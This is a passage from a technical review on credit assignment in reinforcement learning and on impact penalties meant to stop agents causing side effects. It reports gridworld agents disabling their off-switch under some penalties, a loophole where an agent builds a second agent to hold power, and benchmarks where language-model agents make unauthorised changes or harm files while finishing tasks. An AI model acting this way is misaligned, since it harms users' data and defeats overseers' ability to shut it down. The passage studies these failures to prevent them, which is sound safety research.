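Suppose the agent chooses between actions *a* and *b* equally often, and *y* follows *a* 80% of the time and *b* 20% of the time. Then *y* occurs in half of all runs, and in 80% of those runs the action was *a*. The ratio of an action's probability given *y* to its overall probability is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for *a* and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for *b*. If the choice made no difference to *y*, both ratios would be 1.

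The value of an action, meaning the average return after taking it, is then

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ · h(a | x, X_k) / π(a | x) · R_k ].

Here r is the immediate reward, X_k and R_k are the state and reward k steps later, and γ is the discount, which reduces later rewards. E is the average over runs of the ordinary policy. Relative to the policy's average, each later reward has a weight of h/π − 1, which is +0.6 for a and −0.6 for the alternative. If an action didn't influence a reward, the weight is 0, so that reward drops out at once instead of having to average out. The agent can also use a single run to assign credit to actions it didn't take.

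Estimating h means guessing an action from the states before and after it, as in Lamb and colleagues' multi-step inverse model. Like Ye's agency gain, the ratio misses the effects of predictable actions. If an agent restarts a server after every alert, the ratio is always 1, so the restarts get no credit.

### Rewards instead of states

The method also has trouble with detailed states. If the agent made a backup, the folder contains one at the end, so the final state reveals the first action with certainty. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, the weight is +1, and the backup gets full credit for the colleague's 10 points. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the hindsight method becomes REINFORCE without a baseline. They point out that at some level of detail, almost every action leads to a slightly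 different state.

Their remedy, counterfactual contribution analysis, replaces the later state with the reward, or with a description u of whatever gave the reward:

w(x, a, u) = P(a | x, u) / π(a | x) − 1.

The agent makes a backup in half of the runs in which the colleague gives 10 points, the same share as in all runs. The weight is therefore 0, and the backup gets no credit for those points.

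Meulemans and colleagues tested this on a track where the agent can pick up a key at the start and then collects apples of varying value. 100 steps later, it can open a door to a treasure if it has the key. When the researchers supplied exact weights, contribution analysis solved the task almost immediately, while the state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the state-based method also credited picking up the key for the apple rewards. Contribution analysis also did best when neural networks had to learn the weights. It did worse when some apples were worth exactly as much as the treasure, because the agent could no longer tell a reward's source from its size. A version that used learned features of the rewarding object handled this case.

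Ramesh and colleagues found another weakness in contribution analysis, which uses hindsight only for later rewards and treats the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. In their 50-step umbrella task, only the first action matters, and it determines whether the last reward is +0.02 or −0.02. The reward at each of the other steps is randomly −0.08 or +0.12. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, contribution analysis learned much more slowly than a version that also applied them to the immediate reward. In a simpler problem with two actions, applying hindsight to the immediate reward cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. They also found that ordinary methods remain preferable when informative feedback comes soon after an action.

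Despite its name, counterfactual contribution analysis uses weights that correspond to interventions, not full counterfactuals, as Meulemans and colleagues note. The weights therefore describe an action's effect in general, not its effect on one occasion.

### Subtracting the luck

Mesnard and colleagues try to hold the luck of the particular run fixed. In their example, Alice plays football with children she has never met. She plays rather badly, but her partner Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, REINFORCE makes everything Alice did more likely. Subtracting the usual baseline doesn't help, because Alice couldn't know beforehand how good Megan was, so the baseline is calculated from an even chance of winning and equals 0.

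After the match, Alice does know how good Megan is. If a team with Megan in it wins 95% of the time, the baseline should be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and Alice's credit drops from 1 to 0.1. In general, the credit is

G − V(x, Φ),

where Φ is information from later in the run. In the folder example, let Φ be whether the colleague was having a good day. The average return is 10.5 on good days and 0.5 on bad ones, so a backup gets +0.5 every time and skipping it gets −0.5. The sorting always gets exactly 0.

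Not all later information is suitable. Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average update unchanged because

Σ π(a | x) ∇ log π(a | x) · b = b · ∇ Σ π(a | x) = b · ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the possible actions. This works only if b doesn't vary with the action, since otherwise b can't move outside the sum. Suppose Φ also includes whether the folder has a backup. The baseline is then 11 after a backup on a good day, 10 after a skipped backup on a good day, and so on. It always equals the return, the credit is always 0, and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of learned helplessness, because all outcomes look like chance. Megan's skill is a suitable baseline because Alice didn't affect it. The number of shots Megan took would not be suitable if Alice's passes had set some of them up.

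Mesnard and colleagues prove that if Φ is independent of the action, given the state, the update is unbiased and the credit varies no more than with the ordinary baseline. They train a network to compute Φ as a summary of the run that predicts the return, with a penalty if a second network can guess the action from it. Byrd and colleagues' world model uses similar adversarial training to keep information about the agent's actions out of the uncontrollable part of its latent state.

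In one test, the agent had to match a number between −10 and 10, and the researchers added noise to its reward. As the noise increased, ordinary policy-gradient learning got much worse, but the hindsight baseline was largely unaffected. With very little noise, the hindsight baseline did worse. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so the method attributed part of the agent's own effect to chance.

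The researchers also used a key-and-door task in which each apple was worth 1 or 10, depending on the run, and opening the door was worth 1. An actor-critic method, which combines a policy with a learned estimate of value, needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. The hindsight baseline quickly and consistently learned to open it.

### Replaying a run with other actions

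Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, compute credit by replaying the run itself.

1. Record a run of T steps and its return Y.
2. Choose a set Z of steps, and replace the action at each of them with one drawn from a baseline policy.
3. Replay the run. While the state and action match the recording, reuse the recorded next state and reward. Where they differ, draw new ones from the simulator.
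4. Compute f(Z) = Y − Y_Z, where Y_Z is the return of the replay.

The credit for the action at step t is its Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing gains among the players of a cooperative game:

φ_t = Σ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ].

The sum runs over all sets Z that don't include t, and |Z| is the number of steps in Z. You can get the same result by replacing the actions one by one in a random order, noting how much f changes when step t's action is replaced, and averaging over all orders.

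Replacing actions in sets matters because actions can depend on each other. Suppose an agent fetches a key and opens a door for a reward of 1, and the baseline policy does neither. Replacing either action loses the reward, so testing them one at a time would give each a credit of 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value gives each ½. If either of two actions would have been enough to earn the reward, a case called overdetermination, testing them one at a time would give both a credit of 0. The Shapley value again gives each ½.

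Li and colleagues prove that their values satisfy four criteria.

- An action with no effect on the return gets no credit.
- An action with an effect gets some.
- An action gets more credit if the alternatives it improved on were more probable.
- For the same alternatives, a larger effect earns more credit.

The credits add up to the difference between the actual return and the return if every action were replaced. Training on these credits instead of the original rewards does not change the best policy.

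The third step of the replay assumes that luck is independent for different states and actions, which is debatable. If the replay changes how the agent sorted the files, it also redraws the colleague's mood, which in reality would have stayed the same. The sorting would then get credit on days when the colleague was in a good mood and an equal amount of blame on days when the mood was bad. Making the mood part of the state from the start avoids this, but requires knowing about it. Li and colleagues list the assumption among their method's limitations.

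### A hundred steps of skill or luck

The main test is a task of 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss gives a reward of about 1 or 0 at the second step, whatever the agent does. The actions between the first and last have no effect. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and then the right final action, which earns about twice as much on average as the luck branch.

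The first and last actions on the skill branch should therefore get credit. On the luck branch, only the first action should, because it led there. We can calculate the credits by hand for a smaller version with two decisions, where the luck branch gives its reward immediately and the policy and the baseline both choose at random.

| Run | Credit for the first action | Credit for the last action |
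|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right final action | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Skill branch, wrong final action | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| Luck branch, toss won | 1/4 | 0 |
| Luck branch, toss lost | −1/4 | 0 |

The last action on the luck branch correctly gets no credit. Choosing the luck branch gets an average credit of 0, less than the 1/8 for choosing the skill branch in a successful run. But when the agent wins the toss, choosing the luck branch gets more, 1/4. That is defensible for that run, since the agent did better than it could have expected elsewhere. Still, luck disappears from the first action's credit only in the average over many runs.

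Harutyunyan and colleagues' method fails on this task because both branches end with the same observation. That observation doesn't help predict the first action, so the ratio is 1 and the choice of branch gets no credit for the final reward.

Li and colleagues trained each method 50 times from different random starting points. They counted a run as a success if, for 200 episodes in a row, the policy gave the best action at least roughly 90% probability at every decision that mattered. With no noise in the rewards, several older methods did as well as theirs or better, because theirs estimated the credits from a single replay per run. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the reward at every step. Over 100 steps, this gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the agent's choices are worth at most 1 point. With this noise, their method did better than all the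 others, and both REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, failed. Most of the noise is identical in the recording and the replay, so it cancels when one return is subtracted from the other.

A related task also has 100 steps, but only the first action matters, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Li and colleagues' method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and about 5% for PPO. Their method needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode took twice as many simulated steps, so it used about half as many steps in total.

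All these tasks are tiny, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. In the shared folder, that would mean resetting the colleague's laptop as well. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how a recorded run would have differed under other actions, and uses its predictions as the baseline. They found that such a model is easier to learn than an ordinary world model when the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the agent's effects, because the model needs to predict only what the action would have changed. The rest is already in the recording.

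### Credit for language-model agents

Developers often train language-model agents with GRPO, a method that runs a task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's rewards. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) points out that these comparisons summarise whole runs and don't identify which step changed the outcome. If the agent finishes its task in a run where it also deleted a budget spreadsheet, training makes the deletion more likely along with the run's other actions.

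Newer methods divide the credit more finely. *VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to each turn, then adjusts it for individual tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces. In one successful run in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp.

| Turn | Credit for the turn | Adjustments for some of its words |
|---|---|---|
| Go to desk 1 | 1.494 | not given |
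| Pick up book 4 | 2.348 | "take" +0.180, "from" −0.695 |
| Use desk lamp 1 | 1.875 | "desklamp" +0.421, "1" +0.441 |

Picking up the book got the most credit, and choosing the right lamp got more than the rest of its turn. These assignments are plausible, but they come from a single illustrative run with no independent measure of what each word contributed. All three steps were needed, so it isn't obvious that one deserves more credit than another. The low credit for "from" is even harder to interpret, since the word is just part of the command for picking something up.

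*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the idea of shared luck to language models. A model picks each word partly at random, so the method reuses the same random numbers when it compares the actual choice with an alternative. The method works only if the agent's tools always give the same result for the same input, or if the training system has stored their results. A live folder with a sync program running meets neither condition. When several agents share a reward, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates one agent's contribution by removing it.

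### Credit in training and knowledge in use

Even if training gives every action exactly the credit it deserves, the agent may not know what it caused. In the skill and luck task, the best policy is to choose the skill branch and then the right final action, and a table with two entries can store that policy. Credit determined those entries during training, but the table contains no record of any run and no estimate of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

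Better credit also doesn't have to lead to a different policy. Mesnard and colleagues' updates are the same on average as REINFORCE's, and Li and colleagues prove that their credits preserve the best policy. Better credit mainly reduces how much experience an agent needs to learn. With enough runs, an agent trained on crude credit could end up behaving like one trained on exact credit. The two might still differ internally, but these experiments measure success rates and the variance of updates, which can't show that difference.

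In several of these methods, the part that works out the credit is also separate from the part that acts. Harutyunyan and colleagues say they use the hindsight probabilities "solely for credit assignment" and never to choose actions. Mesnard and colleagues' policy can't use the hindsight summary to choose an action, because the summary depends on events that haven't happened yet. One could delete both components after training without changing what the agent does. People can also assign credit from outside the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) analyses an agent's failures by changing a step, running the agent forward from there many times and comparing the outcomes. The agent doesn't learn the result unless whoever ran the analysis shows it to the agent.

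The inference is most plausible for a language model that assigns its own credit. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model that acts also evaluates its past steps after learning the outcome. Such a model can make judgements about what its actions contributed. But the method relies on this ability and doesn't show that training creates it. The paper acknowledges that small models may assign credit imprecisely because they reason less well.

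A large network that meets new situations also can't rely on a table. To choose well, it may have to predict what its actions will do, which is knowledge in the first of the three senses, the kind an agent uses. But Mesnard and colleagues note that ordinary action values are about interventions, not counterfactuals, so they don't show whether the spreadsheet would have survived this afternoon without the script.

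Correct credit can also differ from a correct judgement of cause, because credit is relative to a baseline. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step run in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. All the steps get similar credit when the baseline is a random policy, but the steps after the door get almost none when the baseline is a policy that already walks straight towards the goal. During training, the baseline is the agent's own policy. Once the agent always picks up the key, that action gets 0 credit because the typical action it is compared with is also picking up the key, even though the door would have stayed locked without it.

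Finally, credit covers only effects on the reward. If nobody checks the budget spreadsheet when scoring the clean-up, the correct credit for deleting it is 0. Training can then shape the agent's preferences correctly for the reward it receives without giving it any reason to register that the file is gone. Han's experiment showed the reverse case, in which an agent can register what it caused without its lasting preferences being affected.

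## Impact measures: penalising an agent for the changes it makes

An agent that earns its reward for a tidy folder has no reason to spare the budget spreadsheet. The designer could add a penalty for deleting spreadsheets, but would then need another for deleting photographs, another for changing who can open the folder, and so on through everything the agent might disturb. An impact measure replaces that list with a single penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

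r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Many changes are harmless and some are good, so penalising change as such seems crude. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the usual defence: people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change will probably make things worse. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds that designers rarely get a reward right first time. They can redirect a factory robot that went to the wrong place, but correcting its reward won't mend the equipment it broke on the way.

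A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent forbidden to take irreversible actions could never make an omelette. With a penalty of the right weight, the agent would still break eggs for the reward of making an omelette, but wouldn't break a vase in its path just to save a few seconds.

The formula implicitly treats the differences between s and s′, and only those, as caused by the agent. The choice of baseline therefore determines which changes count as caused by the agent.

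### Three baselines

The literature mostly discusses three choices of s′.

- **Starting state.** The baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Every later change counts as the agent's.
- **Inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. This is the but-for test, applied to the whole run.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in its latest step, but had acted as it did before that. This is the but-for test, applied to one action at a time.

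"Doing nothing" here means taking a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

The inaction baseline relies on the but-for test, so it gives the same result as that test in cases of preemption. If the clean-up script deletes the spreadsheet five minutes before the sync program would have, the agent is penalised only for those five minutes, because after that the spreadsheet is missing from the baseline too. This is wrong about who deleted the file, but it roughly reflects how much worse off the colleague is, which suits an impact measure because it is meant to limit damage.

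### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compare the baselines using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In our simplified version, the vase breaks two steps after it goes on the belt, and the episode lasts ten steps. The agent can leave the vase alone, in which case it breaks in step 2. It can take the vase off in step 1 and keep it off. Or it can take the vase off in step 1 and put it back in step 2, in which case it breaks in step 4. After each step, the agent loses 1 point if the vase is broken in the real world but intact in the baseline, or vice versa.

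| Total penalty | Leave the vase | Take it off | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Inaction | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 9 for letting the vase break, even though it did not cause the breakage, so it would take the vase off the belt even without a reward. That is welcome here, but the agent has the same incentive to prevent every change, including those that people want. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish away because eating the sushi would be irreversible. They call this interference, which means preventing changes that the agent did not cause and that its task doesn't require it to prevent.

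The inaction baseline penalises the agent for saving the vase but not for leaving it. The vase in the baseline is broken from step 2 onwards, so an agent that keeps the real one intact receives a penalty of 1 in each of the nine remaining steps. If the reward for taking the vase off is 10, saving it for good earns 10 − 9 = 1, and putting it back earns 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent collects its reward and then lets the vase break. This is called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own work to get back to the baseline.

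The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but it doesn't penalise the agent for putting the vase back. In step 2, the vase is intact whether or not the agent returns it to the belt. By step 4, when the vase breaks, doing nothing in that one step wouldn't save it, so the breakage is part of the baseline. The penalty therefore misses the delayed effect, just as it would miss a deletion that the clean-up agent scheduled for midnight.

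The usual fix is to compare two simulated futures, called inaction rollouts, at each step. One starts from the real state and the other from the baseline state, and the agent does nothing in either. In the last row of the table, the agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever the vase breaks in only one of the two futures. Taking the vase off the belt incurs one penalty and putting it back incurs another, so the agent's total reward is 9 for saving the vase and 8 for returning it to the belt.

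### What counts as a loss

In the table, deviation was measured by the state of one vase. To cover other objects this way, a designer would again have to list every object worth watching, so the main proposals measure how the agent's options have changed. They start from reachability, R(x; y), which is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ is a discount of at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there.

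The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. After any irreversible change, it has its maximum value of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all the states in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

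Suppose a room has two vases and there is no discount. The room has four possible states, since each vase can be intact or broken. When both are intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so d = 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only the state it is in, so d = 3/4.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions that need have nothing to do with the task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a, and let ∅ be the no-op. The penalty is

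Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

multiplied by a weight, λ. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 4 and 9 if it takes a certain action. The penalty before weighting is (6 + 3)/16 = 0.56. Relative reachability counts only lost options as a loss, whereas attainable utility also counts the gain of 3.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable so that it is discouraged from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent in the baseline can achieve nothing. Compared with that baseline, an agent that disables its off-switch gains options and loses none, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalise it.

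Both measures are based on what the agent itself can do, so they miss some effects. If the clean-up agent moves the spreadsheet to an obscure subfolder, the penalty is very small because the agent could easily move it back, even though the colleague may never find it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a more serious loophole. An agent that would be penalised for gaining power can build a second agent to hold that power, and a measure of the first agent's own abilities may not detect this.

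The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. An attainable utility penalty could distinguish the two if the designer chose auxiliary rewards that value clean air, but the designer would then be listing what matters again.

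### Testing the combinations

Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves one square at a time. They combined the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied whether reachability was discounted, and whether the last two measures counted only decreases or all changes. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random starting points.

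Two of the environments were the sushi and vase belts. In the third, a box blocked the agent's way. The shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one pushed it aside. Both routes were strictly irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The table lists the measures that led to the desired behaviour.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
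|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability only | All | Relative reachability, attainable utility |
| Inaction | All | Undiscounted unreachability, undiscounted relative reachability counting only decreases | Relative reachability, attainable utility |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | All | All | Relative reachability, attainable utility |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on its behaviour. The two successes with the vase under the inaction baseline have a different explanation. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back and let it break. Without discounting, it has therefore lost no options and receives no penalty, so it has nothing to offset.

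Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three with the inaction baseline, provided it counted only decreases in reachability.

That last combination failed a fourth test, in which the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent left the switch alone if the penalty counted all changes, but disabled it if the penalty counted only decreases. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test the stepwise baseline here, because their rollout method assumed a deterministic environment.

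Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in five gridworlds. The version with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on all changes gave the best outcome in all five. They then altered one feature at a time. With the inaction baseline, the agent put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. When the penalty counted only decreases, the agent disabled its off-switch.

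Without the rollouts, the agent also disabled the switch, which shows how much a short-sighted comparison can miss. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the calculation assumes the agent could still disable the switch in the next step, so the difference is only 1. But an agent that kept doing nothing would soon be off, and comparing against that future gives a penalty of about 250.

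The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, agents with this baseline left the off-switch alone under every penalty tested, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and report that an agent with this baseline leaves the switch alone only at weights above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 and kept whichever worked best.

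That way of choosing the weight makes the results look better than a designer could expect in practice. Krakovna and colleagues selected β using a score of true performance that included side effects and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score could use it as the reward. The common alternative is to start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to causing damage, with no acceptable behaviour in between.

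Turner and colleagues' most surprising result is that five random auxiliary rewards were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually correlates with its ability to achieve others. But the evidence comes only from tiny worlds, where most goals depend on the same few objects. A random sample of goals for a file system might not include any that involve the budget.

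### Future tasks and the open door

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derived a similar measure from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people will later want other things done in the same place. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a future task, defined as reaching a randomly chosen goal state. If task i would take N_i(s) steps from the current state s, it contributes γ to the power N_i(s).

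On its own, this reward leads to interference. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent has a reason to keep the customer from eating it. To prevent this, the method imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. The real agent earns the reward for a task only once both have reached the goal, so the task contributes

γ to the power max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)).

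Suppose that putting flowers in a vase takes two steps and γ is 0.9. The real agent gets 0.9² = 0.81 if it leaves the vase intact and 0 if it breaks it. But if the vase would have broken anyway, the second agent can never finish the task, and the real agent gets 0 whether or not it saves the vase. In a deterministic world, no policy can earn more of this reward than doing nothing, because the reward depends on the larger of the two agents' step counts, which is never less than the second agent's. The real agent therefore has no incentive to interfere.

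In experiments with exact calculations, the agent took the sushi in every episode when the baseline policy was left out and never when it was included, as predicted. Both versions avoided the side effects in the vase and box environments, and in a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way. A simpler method, which rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state, failed in that puzzle because collecting a coin is irreversible and forfeits the reward at once. The approach already had trouble with a three-box puzzle, which is smaller than any real office. The exact method ran out of memory, and a neural network that approximated it reduced the side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04.

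The 2020 paper also went back to the inaction baseline, which measures from the beginning of the run, because of a problem with the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. In the inaction baseline, the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

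Closing the door is also offsetting, so a good baseline should encourage some offsetting and prevent the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to separate the two, by rewarding the result rather than the act. In the conveyor-belt example, suppose the agent gets 2 for every step that ends with the vase intact, instead of 10 for taking it off the belt. With the inaction baseline, saving the vase then earns 20 minus a penalty of 9, or 11. Putting it back earns 6 − 2 = 4, and leaving it on the belt earns 2.

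Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks have no final result to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal graph to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The agent would be allowed to close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop. The designer then has to supply the graph, and the proposal covers only tasks with a definite goal.

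### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues note that it probably means a crash for an agent driving a car on a motorway. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash at every moment of the journey. As Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018, such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. Software agents have the same problem. If an agent has taken a database offline to move it to another server, stopping now would leave the database offline, so any damage less serious than an outage may add little to the agent's penalty.

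Rollouts can make matters worse because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare to land. They suggest having the simulated agent continue with its current policy, but then the penalty for an action depends on what the agent plans to do later.

Inaction has no settled definition. It could mean repeating a no-op, switching the agent off, or never having installed it. The last removes the effects of the agent's presence, including how people behave around it.

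Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should be what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. The second view is closer to causal self-attribution, and it works well in the sushi example but badly in the car example. An agent that has taken the wheel is responsible for steering, so if it stops, its omission causes the crash. A baseline of "following the road" would reflect this, but someone has to know the agent's role before they can specify that baseline.

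### Chance and chaos

Many environments are so sensitive that almost any action changes nearly everything in the long run. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which alters the weather slightly and eventually changes who is born. If the penalty counts all these changes, it will be so large for any action that the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. The problem is worst for an agent that predicts physics very accurately, because it can foresee more of the changes.

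Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure should count only predictable effects. That is sensible, but if "predictable" means predictable by the agent, the agent is again excused for effects it could not predict.

Another proposal, which Lindner and colleagues take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. This means comparing how likely each state is given the agent's actions with how likely it is under the baseline policy, averaging over everything else that might vary. Differences due to chaos then mostly cancel.

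An example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper suggests why averages may not be enough to measure an agent's impact. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase on 10% of occasions. The agent should not interfere when this happens, or break the vase itself at other times. But an agent could catch the vase whenever the person knocks it, and smash it on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase would still survive 90% of the time, as it would without the agent. A measure based only on the probabilities of the final state would therefore show no impact, even though the agent changed the outcome on one occasion in five.

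Averages hid the effects of individual server restarts in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the penalty should compare the agent's effects with one specific counterfactual, in which it is already settled whether the person would walk in. A simulator can provide this counterfactual by reusing the same random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to obtain it outside a simulator.

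### Language-model agents

Very little work applies such penalties to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on these agents has mostly dealt with side effects at evaluation time. One exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts the penalty from attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models. Attainable utility preservation itself needs an estimate of how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could still obtain after every possible action, and nobody has such estimates for an agent with a command line and a network connection.

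Tests for side effects are more common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of changes the user authorised, and any other change counts as a side effect. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% had at least one side effect. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, and 8.4% for the other tasks. One example of an ambiguous request is to forward a colleague's email when two have the same subject line.

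These figures depend on a strict definition of permission. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%. The trade-off that β controls in an impact measure also appears here. When the researchers told three of the models to confirm before acting, unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but the models' task completion rates also fell by 13–17 percentage points.

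*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 150 tasks, each with one program that checks whether the agent did the job and another that checks for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent must append one file to another with a script that is safe to run repeatedly. An agent can meet that requirement by emptying the first file after copying it, which nobody asked for. Four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but completed only 37% without causing the harm.

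The second figure is a poor guide to how often coding agents do damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by rewording harmless tasks until a weaker agent completed them harmfully, and discarded the tasks that never produced harm. The figure does show that stronger models also cause harm on these tasks, and that checking only whether the task was completed would miss it.

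Neither benchmark has to solve the problem of the baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* takes the agent's changes from its trajectory and replays them on the initial state, so nothing else changes. Chen and colleagues inspect the final state of a sandbox in which the agent works alone. When the agent is the only source of change, the starting state is the same as the inaction baseline, so the agent caused any difference from it. In a shared folder where a sync program also changes files, the tests would need a way to work out what would have happened without the agent.

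### What the agent has to know

An exact penalty requires the same knowledge, because to compute d(s; s′) with either inaction baseline, the agent needs a model of the world without its own act. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model. In 2020 they let it learn one from its own experience of doing nothing, and if it had never waited in a state, they assumed that the state would stay the same. This worked about as well in their gridworlds. But wherever that assumption is wrong, the agent treats a change that would have happened anyway as its own, which is the mistake that leads to interference. An agent that hardly ever waits would have to rely on the assumption almost everywhere.

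If an agent misjudges which changes it caused, its penalty will therefore be wrong too. Suppose the sync program deletes the spreadsheet because the colleague no longer wants it, and the agent's model leaves out the sync program. The predicted baseline still contains the spreadsheet, so the agent is penalised for the loss until it restores the file, against the colleague's wishes. If the model wrongly predicts that the sync program is about to delete a file, the agent can delete that file itself with almost no penalty. An agent with the same mistaken model of the disk as the one that deleted 48,000 files would expect no penalty for deleting them. Raising β corrects none of these errors, because β multiplies a penalty of zero when the agent overlooks its own effect, and a larger β strengthens the incentive to interfere when the agent mistakes another program's effect for its own.

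## Effects that pass through other agents
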